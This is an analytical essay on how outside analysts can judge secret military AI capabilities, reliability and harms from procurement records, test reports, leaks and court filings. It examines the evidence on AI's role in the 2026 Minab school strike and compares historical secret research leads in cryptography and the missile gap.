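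*U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020) used the fiscal year 2020 research budgets of the American armed services and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The budgets showed that much of the AI research aimed to make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous, and they did not mention safety or security features for most of the programmes. The study covered only early-stage research, and Konaev and colleagues expected that many of the projects would never produce anything usable.

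For China, requests to suppliers are more informative. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. They found the requests with keyword searches and a language model, translated them with a language model, and read a large subset themselves. The PLA asked for software to support targeting, detect American ships and submarines, recognise people by how they walk, and make deepfakes. Most budgets were small and deadlines short, often three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was seeking experiments and prototypes.

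Like the 2020 contracts, the requests show what the PLA wanted more clearly than what it has. They leave out everything the PLA classified, and Probasco and colleagues found no major weapons systems in the requests. The small experiments that do appear may just be what the PLA is willing to advertise, so they don't show that most of its work is on that scale.

Contract awards are somewhat stronger evidence, because they show that a supplier took the job. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* used 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years and identified 1,560 organisations that had won at least one. But an award does not show that the supplier delivered anything that worked.

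### What a system can do

Armed forces hide a system's abilities by classifying its test scores and the data and tools they have added to it. When they use a commercial model, analysts can still learn some of what the system can do by testing the public version.

Outside analysts can learn some of how China's military uses AI from its procurement documents. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* finds, from three years of these documents, that the People's Liberation Army is adopting commercially available language models. If a request names a publicly downloadable model, outside researchers can run it and test how well it translates intercepted radio messages or plans a supply route.

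The result is a rough minimum for what the PLA could have, since it could always use the public model unchanged. The PLA may have made the model more capable by training it further on secret data or connecting it to other software. But its units may actually have something less capable than the public model, if they run an older or smaller copy on limited computers, or nothing at all if the project failed.

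Specifications in the requests similarly need careful reading, because buyers often ask for things they don't yet have. One request was for software that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. A specification that demanding may be evidence that the buyer lacks that capability.

Satellite images can show hardware, such as the number of drones at a base or the size of a data centre and its power supply, but they reveal very little about software. Two drones may look identical from orbit even though one needs a pilot and the other can choose its own target.

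### How reliable a system is

The most informative document on Maven's reliability may be one that the public can't read. In February 2026 the Pentagon's Office of Inspector General issued a classified evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had integrated Maven, and it has not released even a redacted version. The federal oversight website's entry for the report, *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*, lists one recommendation, which is still open and whose text is also classified. Outsiders therefore know that the auditors wanted something changed, but the problem could be anything from a dangerous error rate to poor record-keeping.

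Public test reports have been a better source on weapons in general. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to check whether weapons work in realistic conditions. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers 28 system evaluations. The office was able to judge the operational effectiveness of 11 systems and found four effective. Over the previous nine years it had judged 53 per cent effective, but with only 11 systems the drop could easily be due to chance.

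The office also grades the tests themselves. It considered 16 of 26 adequate, six partly adequate and four inadequate, for reasons including unrealistic conditions and too little data. These grades help outsiders judge how much to trust a test result. However, the report's table of contents has no separate entry for Maven.

This source became harder to use on 30 July 2026, when the testing office restricted 25 years of its unclassified annual reports to holders of a Pentagon access card, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Pentagon officials also withheld that year's public audit of the F-35 fighter, for the first time in more than 20 years. Both changes followed cuts that reduced the testing office's staff from 126 to 30.

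Without official scores, the public has to rely on figures that reporters repeat from one another, and these can conflict. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) says Maven's accuracy can fall to 30 per cent or less in desert terrain like western Iraq. DeepLearning.AI's summary of a 2024 Bloomberg story said the system did worse outside deserts. The two accounts might describe different versions of the system or different weather, or one might be wrong, and no public test report shows which explanation is right.

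### How armed forces use a system

Armed forces classify the details of their operations, so outside analysts learn how AI is used mainly from speeches, leaks and lawsuits. Much of what matters, such as how carefully a tired officer checks a list, may not be recorded at all.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gave one of the fullest official accounts of Maven on 12 March 2026, during the Iran war. He was speaking at a conference held by Palantir, which makes Maven, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. He therefore had little reason to discuss the software's failures. His account is good evidence that the military used Maven in the war, but it does not show what the software contributed to any one strike.

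Later writers can add details that the original account did not include. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" about 1,000 targets on the first day. Central Command had said only that it struck about 1,000 targets. Kane and Chaudhry may have had other evidence, but an analyst should not treat their claim as an official one.

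Leaks can supply details that speeches leave out. Israeli officers, for example, described 20-second checks of Lavender's targets, which no government would publicize. Marijan reports Israel's response that AI does not select targets without human involvement. That response leaves open how much the humans do, which was the subject of the officers' main complaint.

Court records have an advantage over both, because people can face penalties for lying in a sworn statement. Most of what the public knows about what a supplier can see on a classified network comes from Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon. For intelligence agencies, Patel points to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on government surveillance in secret. Congress required officials to review the court's most significant opinions for release, and the redacted versions showed how some programmes worked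 and whether agencies had followed the rules. But courts address only the disputes that reach them, and a family whose house was bombed by a foreign army can rarely get a case to court.

### What harm a system did

To link a death to an AI system, someone has to establish who died, which strike killed them and whether software helped choose the target. Relatives and reporters can often identify the victim, and satellite images can show the damage, but usually only the military's records can show what the software did.

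Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, investigated one such death with the British newspaper *The Independent*. On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore of Central Command told Bloomberg that month that computer vision had helped find targets. The Pentagon later accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. His brother said he was standing a few metres from a parked car when a strike hit it. The family received a condolence letter that did not describe the circumstances.

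When the reporters asked whether AI had caused the mistake, a military spokesperson replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. The second answer weakens the first, since a command that can't tell which strikes used AI can't confidently rule it out for one of them. But it doesn't prove that AI was involved, because Moore had spoken about the night's targets in general and nobody has published a record of this strike.

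The military may have no records of AI's role in a strike. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's reviews of civilian harm and reports that the reviews have not examined the technology used to choose targets. Declassifying the review of al-Rawi's death might therefore reveal nothing about AI.

Images alone can also mislead analysts about why a civilian building was hit. During the Iran war, the White House said every target was a legitimate military target, while *The New York Times* and others reported visible destruction of civilian buildings. Critics blamed too much reliance on AI, according to the Arms Control Association. Pictures of a ruined building can be evidence against the White House's claim, but they aren't evidence for the critics' explanation, because a human analyst with an old map could have made the same mistake.

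### Selective disclosure

The facts that become public are not a random sample, because officials can declassify a success and leave a failure classified without saying anything false.

A case from Syria shows both what outsiders can find out and what secrecy still hides, although there is no sign that AI was involved. In 2023 Central Command (CENTCOM) announced on Twitter that it had targeted a senior Al Qaeda leader, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2023). Reporters and civil society groups then found that the dead man had no ties to Al Qaeda, and a Pentagon official said the department was "no longer confident" that it had killed a leader. CENTCOM eventually acknowledged that its forces had misidentified their target and killed a civilian, Lutfi Hasan Masto. It published its conclusion that the strike was lawful but said that many of the facts were classified, so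 outsiders could not see much of the evidence for that conclusion.

Similarly, Moore credited the algorithms when the 2024 strikes looked like a success. Two years later, when a reporter asked about a student's death, the military could not say whether the algorithms had played a part.

Leakers also choose what to reveal. The officers who described Lavender may have wanted to stop a practice they thought wrong, or to shift blame onto a machine or their commanders. The unnamed sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* may have had the opposite motive, to shift blame from a machine to people. Such motives don't make the sources wrong, but they do affect which details the sources leave out.

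People with clearances might correct both officials and leakers, but they can't publish their evidence. The inspector general's staff presumably know more about Maven's weaknesses than any journalist, but the public knows only that they made one recommendation, which is classified. Research for the military can also come out late. *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2020) was delivered to the US Air Force in October 2018 but not published until March 2020. By then, according to its preface, it no longer described the current state of the subject.

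Analysts can partly correct for this by asking what a source would have said if the facts had been different. Stanley would probably have praised Maven at a Palantir conference whether its error rate was 2 or 20 per cent, so his praise is almost no evidence about the error rate. The Pentagon's admission that it killed al-Rawi is much more informative, because the department would hardly have made it on weak evidence.

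### What silence is worth

The same reasoning applies when no report appears. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a country has a secret programme to build drones that choose their own targets. Open sources have a 30 per cent chance of reporting the programme if it exists, and a 5 per cent chance of falsely reporting one if it doesn't, perhaps because a journalist misreads a contract.

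Of 1,000 hypothetical countries in this position, 200 have the programme, and open sources report it in 60 of those. Open sources also wrongly report a programme in 40 of the other 800.

| | Programme exists | No programme | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sources report a programme | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Open sources are silent | 140 | 760 | 900 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

If open sources contain no report of the programme, the country is one of the 900 in the second row, and 140 of those have the programme, so the analyst's estimate should fall from 20 per cent to 140/900, or 15.6 per cent. If there is a report, the estimate should rise to 60/100, or 60 per cent. A report therefore changes the estimate far more than the absence of one does.

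Silence is stronger evidence against a programme's existence when open sources are good at finding programmes. If they reported 90 per cent of the real ones, only 20 of the 200 would escape notice, and silence would lower the estimate to 20/780, or 2.6 per cent. An analyst who says "we would have heard about it" is assuming a reporting rate of around 90 per cent. That may be reasonable for a new aircraft carrier, which is hard to hide, but not for software on a classified network. Removing sources such as the Pentagon's test reports lowers the rate further, so silence about a weapon's faults is less reassuring than it was.

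A second report strengthens the evidence only if it is independent of the first. An independent report with the same chances of being right or wrong would raise the estimate from 60 to 90 per cent, but if the second reporter only repeated the first, the estimate should stay at 60. This matters for Maven because so much of the public detail comes from one reporter, Katrina Manson.

All these inputs are guesses, and the reporting rate is especially hard to estimate. An analyst could take secret programmes that later became public and count how many the press had reported beforehand. But this would leave out programmes that are still secret, which open sources are least likely to reveal, so it would probably overestimate the reporting rate. The example is most useful for checking how much a conclusion depends on an unknown number.

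### Ways to work without the missing facts

An analyst who can't find a number can sometimes work out the range it must fall within. The Pentagon's test office judged four of the 28 systems in its report effective and seven less than fully effective, and did not judge the other 17. If none of those 17 were effective, the share of effective systems was 14 per cent, and if all of them were, it was 75 per cent. This range is too wide to settle an argument about American weapons, but it rules out the claim that the report shows most of them to be useless.

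Analysts can set less firm bounds on harm. In the war against Islamic State, Airwars tracked at least 8,198 civilian deaths from the actions of the US-led coalition, which admitted to 1,437 casualties. The coalition's figure is a fairly safe minimum, since the coalition had no reason to invent victims. Airwars's count is not a maximum, because some deaths go unreported, and it may include deaths that other forces caused. Neither figure separates strikes that used AI from those that didn't. The number of civilians killed with AI's help on the night al-Rawi died could be zero, since nobody has shown that software chose his attackers' target.

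Outside analysts can still draw useful conditional conclusions. They can't tell whether the Pentagon has retrained a commercial model for its classified networks, but they can say that if it hasn't, the classified copy will share the weaknesses that researchers have found in the public one. An official who knows the answer can then apply the conclusion without revealing anything. However, readers may forget the "if" and later cite the analysis as proof that the Pentagon's model has those weaknesses.

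When even a range is unavailable, an analyst can set out several scenarios and look for a policy that works in all of them. Suppose a parliament is deciding whether to require a second person to check every target that software proposes, and it doesn't know how often the software is wrong. Assume the software proposes 1,000 targets, each extra check takes five minutes, and the checkers catch half the mistakes.

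| Share of proposed targets that are wrong | Wrong targets | Mistakes the extra check catches | Extra staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 83 hours |
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 83 hours |
| 40% | 400 | 200 | 83 hours |

If members of parliament think that preventing five wrongful attacks is worth 83 hours of work, they can support the extra check without knowing the error rate. But they need the error rate to decide on a ban. A ban looks sensible if 40 per cent of the targets are wrong, but if only 1 per cent are, it might lead to more deaths, because human analysts working alone could make more mistakes.

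This approach is limited by what the writer of the scenarios could imagine. The table assumes that checkers catch half the mistakes, but they might catch almost none if they approve each target in a few seconds, as some of the Israeli officers described. Policies that work in every scenario also tend to be modest. For example, a rule that commanders must record whether AI helped choose each target would be useful however well the software worked, and it would have let the military answer the question about al-Rawi.

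### The case for secrecy

Armed forces have good reasons to hide some of these facts. If an enemy learned that a recognition model fails on vehicles under wet netting, it would cover its vehicles with wet netting. Marijan, who favours more openness, also accepts that too much detail about how a system works could show attackers how to poison its data or interfere with its operation.

Facts that are harmless separately can also become dangerous together. *Information Environment* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the example of an aircraft carrier. A news article announces that the ship has sailed, and a navy press release confirms which ports it has visited. Ship-tracking websites list its coordinates, sailors' families post photographs from a port visit, and a social media group names crew members who have been promoted. Someone who combined these details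 could predict the carrier's route and attack it with drones, or find a sailor's family and threaten them. GAO investigators found this kind of material online, and Pentagon security officials told GAO the scenarios were realistic.

AI systems could be exposed in the same way. Suppose one public document shows that engineers trained a model mostly on pictures of deserts, another shows that a particular brigade relies on it, and a local newspaper reports that the brigade is moving to Norway for the winter. An enemy could combine these facts, none of which is worth classifying on its own, to work out where and when the software is most likely to fail.

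Careful open research consists largely of piecing together scattered facts, and the better it is, the more an enemy can learn from it. The Pentagon justified restricting its test reports by saying that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

The argument is sound in principle, but there is little public evidence for it. The auditors' scenarios are hypothetical. The auditors also cite a real case from 2011, in which a military enthusiast's social media posts revealed details of American air operations in Libya, but they describe what an enemy could have learned, not an attack that followed. Most of the dangerous material in the scenarios is about people and movements, such as family photographs and ship positions. In response, the GAO recommended better training and security checks, which are very different from hiding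 test results.

Restricting old reports also does little to stop a foreign intelligence service, which had 25 years to download them. POGO, a watchdog group that has posted its own copies, found on 17 August that the files still opened on the Pentagon's website for anyone who knew the address. The restriction therefore hinders voters more than foreign spies. Restricting future reports would offer more protection, because they would describe weaknesses that no enemy has read about yet.

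Publication can protect soldiers too. Before the testing office existed, the American military sent troops into combat with M16 rifles that it hadn't tested properly, and the rifles failed. In Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross argue that publishing the reports helps get such faults fixed. Congress has already tried to balance the two risks. According to POGO, the law requires an unclassified annual report that can be distributed without restriction. The testing office can put sensitive findings in separate classified reports, as it does for missile defence.

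Researchers can reduce the danger by leaving out details that their argument doesn't need. An analyst arguing for independent checks on a targeting system needs to show roughly how often it errs, but not which camouflage fools it or which brigade depends on it. Probasco and colleagues quoted from Chinese military requests but did not cite individual documents, partly because the material was sensitive. The requests have since gone offline, so readers who want to check a quotation have to contact the researchers.

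## What is publicly known about AI's part in the Minab school strike?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon investigated, but in October its leaders planned to hold back the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, so public knowledge of AI's part comes mostly from unnamed officials. Their accounts leave little doubt that the military was using the Maven Smart System that day. It is less clear whether Maven proposed the school as a target, or whether people trusted it to catch a mistake they should have caught themselves.

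### The strike and the number of dead

The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that satellite images show a single compound in 2013 and a fence between the school and the base by 2016. Eight munitions experts reviewed a video for The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) and thought it showed an American Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building near the school. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that a UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a missile that missed the base.

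The US government has not formally accepted responsibility for the strike. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry pointed to American forces. On 7 March, President Trump said the strike was "done by Iran", according to ProPublica. In late June he was still saying "I don't think it was us" (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In July he told Fox News that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible (Cohen, CNN, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

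The most detailed count of the dead came from the prosecutor in Minab. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, lists 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Other counts are higher, including one from Iran's Press TV that the Russian state outlet Sputnik repeats in *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026).

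| Who gave the figure | People killed | Children among them | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor in Minab, April | 156 | 120 | DeCamp |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 | Straight Arrow News |
| Bloomberg | More than 150 | At least 123 | The Straits Times |
| Press TV, November | 168 | 123 | Sputnik |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 | Cohen |
| Iranian officials, July | More than 175 | Not given | Stewart and Ali |

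Reports give 168 both as the total death toll and as the number of children killed, so someone has probably misread the figure. The UN mission counted at least 178 dead across Minab and a second strike. The second strike killed 22, which implies that at least 156 people died in Minab.

Banafsheh Zand, an Iranian-American journalist, said in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* that every figure came from the Iranian government's side, and she doubted that dozens of boys would have been at a girls' school. But a father told The Washington Post that his sons, aged seven and eight, died there. A local media organisation with government ties sat in on that interview, so his account isn't fully independent evidence either.

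### Questions and first explanations in March

On 11 March, The Washington Post reported that the building had been on an American target list. One source said analysts had identified it as a factory. Another said an arms depot in the same area was on the list, but couldn't say whether the military had hit the school by mistake or had taken it for the depot.

That day 46 Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth, and about 120 House Democrats did so the next day, according to The National. The House members asked what part AI had played in choosing targets, assessing intelligence and making legal judgements. Military Times quotes them asking whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, and "If so, did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" Hegseth announced that a general from outside Central Command would investigate, and said of the truth, "we'll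 share it when we have it".

In the meantime, Defense One (2026) argued that the strike showed Maven processing targets faster than people could check them. On 18 March, former officials told Semafor that people were to blame. They said the compound would have been a "deliberate" target, chosen in advance from a list that analysts had built over decades, whereas the military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets. Analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings.

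The former officials knew the targeting process well, but much of what they told Semafor described how it normally works rather than what happened with this target. They also treated human error and AI as rival explanations, though an analyst can leave a record out of date and an officer can then miss the error by trusting software too much.

### The analyst's note and the ignored warnings

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a June *Los Angeles Times* report of a more specific failure. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool was not connected to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Reviewers looked at the building several times afterwards but did not correct its record.

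*The New York Times* reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. But a 2018 satellite image already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). If both accounts are right, the old imagery probably showed a school too, so its age doesn't fully explain the mistake.

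CNN added on 7 July that the military's targeting platform had warned users that some Iranian records needed checking. Senior commanders set the warnings aside because they wanted to move quickly, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). Analysts had updated records on mobile and more threatening targets first and left many fixed sites unverified. These details shifted part of the blame from disconnected databases to the people who approved the strikes.

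Lawmakers' questions changed as new reporting came out. On 24 July, Senator Tim Kaine asked Hegseth why the school had stayed on the list after the analyst's warning and what procedures exist for raising such concerns. None of the seven questions in his letter (Kaine, 2026) mentioned AI.

### Bloomberg's September investigation

Reporting again linked AI to the strike in September, when Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. They listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with faulty intelligence, dated imagery, staff cuts and an order for an overwhelming opening assault that left less time to finalise targets. Some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

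Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports two more of Bloomberg's findings. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing target lists, and Maven helped condense much of that work into minutes. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian harm teams reviewed the site. These teams map where civilians live and suggest safer ways to attack, and Hegseth's cuts had reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one.

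Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting faults in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame. After the strike, the company added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A source told Bloomberg that the new functions had already found some anomalies.

Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", goes too far. The officials named AI as one cause among several, and the Pentagon has not published their findings. Their account is still better evidence than the March explanations because they had worked on the inquiry. But they might have had reasons to favor one cause over another, and outsiders can't check their account against the findings.

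### Why the report is still unpublished

The investigating officer submitted findings to Central Command in April. A US official told Cohen the delay since then was for further investigation, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the system. Other sources said Central Command had "locked down" its interviews with the service members involved, so only a handful of officers could read them. By early July the Pentagon had not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. The official said the investigation was meant to replace that review.

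Congress has tried several ways to get the report. In June senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until he submitted it, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). A House defence bill would give the Pentagon 30 days after the final report is complete to send it to the armed services committee. The Pentagon still called the inquiry ongoing in October, so by its account the 30 days would not have begun, although officials told Bloomberg the report had been all but complete for months. The House provision also would not require the Pentagon to publish the report.

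The Pentagon appears not to have released the report by early December. Iran's vice president for legal affairs said in November that Iran had begun legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries, according to Sputnik. European courts would struggle to make the Pentagon hand over records, and the US government could invoke the state secrets privilege in an American court.

### Was Maven in use, and did it propose the school?

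The evidence that Maven was in use is strong. Five people told The Washington Post that the American and Israeli militaries were using it in their operations, and the Pentagon's AI chief discussed its role in the war at a public conference. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed the use of "a variety of advanced AI tools" but said that people make the final decisions.

It is harder to judge whether Maven proposed the school, partly because "proposed" could mean either that the software found a building in an image and suggested attacking it, or that it moved an existing database entry up a list. The Washington Post reported that Maven suggested targets, ranked them by importance and gave their coordinates during the planning. Planners added hundreds of locations in the final weeks, and one source didn't know whether the school was among them.

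A former senior defence official told the same newspaper that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a list. Kaine's letter, which relies on public reporting, likewise describes the site as a target the department had revalidated for years. If these accounts are right, people put the building on the list, though Maven may still have ranked it or added it to the attack plan.

The UN mission's findings complicate this account. According to Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*, the mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. A commander's whereabouts can change within hours, so the intelligence was presumably recent. It could have moved an old target to the top of the list, whether a person or Maven linked it to that target.

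### Was Maven's output wrong?

If Maven showed officers a military building because the official database listed one, its output was false, but it had copied the database correctly. Calling this an AI error would be misleading, unless officers relied on Maven to notice outdated records.

It therefore matters whether Maven showed that the record was old. CNN's sources said the targeting platform had warned that records were old. Bloomberg's said staff relied on Maven to flag such problems. The warnings may have been in the databases without appearing in Maven, in which case the software's design contributed to the mistake. If they did appear there and people dismissed them, the software worked as it should have.

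Military Times cites Maven's 60 per cent accuracy in recognising objects, but that figure has little bearing on this strike if the target came from a database. Even a perfect image recogniser would not have helped unless somebody had run it on a recent image of the school.

### Did reliance on Maven displace human checks?

The best support for this claim comes from Bloomberg's sources, who described both the shortened preparation and the expectation that Maven would catch old intelligence. Proving it would require showing that people skipped a check because they trusted Maven, and that the check would have found the school.

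A check could easily have found the school, since it had a website. But people had reviewed the building before without changing its record, so another review might also have failed. The American military had misidentified targets before. Crootof (2026) cites a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians.

Other pressures could also explain the missing checks. Spending an hour on each of the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken 125 people one eight-hour day. Central Command could probably have found that many people with more notice. Maven may have made the lack of time seem acceptable, but the order for a huge opening attack and the staff cuts would have limited checking even without Maven. It is also unclear whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional procedure that tests the intelligence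 behind a target.

### Records that would settle the four claims

Some of the relevant records certainly exist, including the interviews and the early damage assessments. Others depend on what the software saved.

| Claim | Records that would settle it | What the Pentagon could release |
|---|---|---|
| Maven was in use that day | Usage logs | A confirmation, which would add little to what officials have already said |
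| Maven proposed the school | The edit history of the target's record, and Maven's log of suggestions | When the entry appeared, and whether a person or software made or ranked it |
| Maven's output was wrong | The label, coordinates and warnings that users saw | Whether a warning appeared, without the images or sensor data |
| Reliance on Maven displaced human checks | Approval times, vetting records and interviews | Times, a list of skipped steps, and interviews with names removed |

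The screens are the most sensitive of these, because they could reveal American sensors and the software's weaknesses. Most of the other answers would reveal almost nothing about methods. The Pentagon has also published this kind of material before. After the 2015 strike in Afghanistan, Central Command released a long, redacted version of its investigation. In July, more than two dozen senators asked only for an unclassified account of what went wrong at Minab and what the department would change. The Pentagon replied publicly that the investigation was ongoing.

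## How far ahead of public knowledge can secret capabilities be?

Secret research has sometimes been years ahead of public research. The cases with the most reliable dates come from cryptography, where the lead ranged from two to sixteen years. In frontier models, the companies that build them have the lead, and it is probably much shorter. Governments may be further ahead of public knowledge in how they use the models.

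A lead here means the time between a secret discovery and the equivalent public one. It is often much shorter than the time the original discovery stays secret.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, for example by sending a courier. Public-key cryptography removes that step. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second key that decrypts it.

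James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, proposed public-key cryptography in a secret paper in 1970 but had no practical method. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973. It relies on multiplying two large prime numbers being easy, while recovering them from the product is very hard. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, worked out how two people could agree on a key over an open line.

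Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a method like Williamson's in 1976, without knowing of the British work, according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. A year later, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced the RSA cipher, which is essentially Cocks's method. GCHQ did not reveal until 1997 that its researchers had made the discoveries first, according to NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*. Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

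| Discovery | At GCHQ | In public research | Lead | Years until GCHQ disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The general idea | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years | 27 |
| A cipher like RSA | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years | 24 |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | 1974 | 1976 | 2 years | 23 |

From 1977 the public had the same mathematics as GCHQ, which was hiding only that it had been first. Calling this case a 27-year lead wrongly includes two decades after the public had caught up.

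GCHQ also missed much of what the idea was good for, and public researchers got further despite starting later. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, points out that GCHQ's mathematicians didn't see the idea as a way to solve the problem of distributing keys, and didn't think of digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Those needs were obvious to people trying to secure business and personal communications, but less so to people working for a military.

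### The DES cipher

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in the mid-1970s with advice from the NSA, and the US government adopted it in 1977. The design was public, but nobody publicly explained how IBM had chosen the numbers in the tables that scramble the data. Critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the tables.

Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a technique called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looks for differences between the outputs that occur more often than they would by chance. These patterns reveal parts of the key. DES resisted the technique surprisingly well, and small changes to its tables made it much weaker.

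Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained why in 1994. The team had known about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it, though critics suspected the tables hid a weakness. After talking to the NSA, IBM kept quiet, because publishing its reasons would have shown other countries how to attack many other ciphers. The lead over public research was about 16 years.

The designers' knowledge had limits too. In 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published a different attack, linear cryptanalysis, which works somewhat better against DES. The tables show no sign that anyone had prepared for it, so the designers apparently had no lead on this technique, even though they were 16 years ahead on a closely related one.

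### The missile gap

Secrecy can also make a rival look stronger than it is. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence estimated that it could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that Soviet factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, tended to give the highest figures, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960.

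American spy satellites began returning photographs in August 1960. By September 1961 intelligence analysts had cut their estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably about four, and the United States had been ahead the whole time.

Many of the people who believed in the missile gap had security clearances, so access to secrets did not prevent the error. Evidence from U-2 spy planes made President Eisenhower doubt the gap, but he couldn't publish it without revealing the flights. A similar error about AI could last longer, because satellites can't observe a model's abilities the way they can count missile launchers. A government that overestimates a rival's secret model may never get comparable evidence that it was wrong.

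### Secrets that never came out

Historians can date only the secrets that have been disclosed, which distorts any average of how long secrets last. Suppose governments made ten secret discoveries in 2005 and will disclose five of them after 10 years and five after 40. A historian working in 2026 would find five discoveries that each stayed secret for 10 years, and might conclude that this was typical. The true average is 25 years.

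Selective disclosure has the opposite effect, because an agency that was behind university researchers has little reason to say so. Even the GCHQ case is incomplete. Schneier noted that outsiders didn't know whether the NSA had invented public-key cryptography before learning of it from the British. The known cases show that a lead of several years is possible, but there are no grounds in them for estimating how common such leads are.

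### Why frontier AI is different

Ellis and Cocks needed little more than paper to develop public-key cryptography in secret. A frontier AI model requires large data centres full of specialised chips, so a government would have to hide a very large project to build a secret model far ahead of public ones.

To get far ahead in secret, a military would also have to outspend the private sector. Pruet and colleagues compare spending by the two. American defence research spending was about $78 billion in 2016, more than seven times the total for all other OECD countries, and about $140 billion in 2025. Private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $100 billion in 2024, and the largest cloud companies were spending several times that amount on AI infrastructure in 2025.

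These figures aren't directly comparable. Much of the private money pays for running commercial services. The defence money also has to pay for developing aircraft, missiles and submarines, so only a small part of the $140 billion can have gone to AI, which strengthens the comparison. The Pentagon is also still asking Congress for data centres where it can train models on classified data, which it would need less if it already had a secret frontier laboratory.

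A few government mathematicians could still find a much more efficient way to train models and keep it secret, as GCHQ did with public-key cryptography. Neither budgets nor satellite images would reveal it. The comparison also covers only the United States. China's government might find it easier to make a private company work on a secret model, and much less is publicly known about that government's spending.

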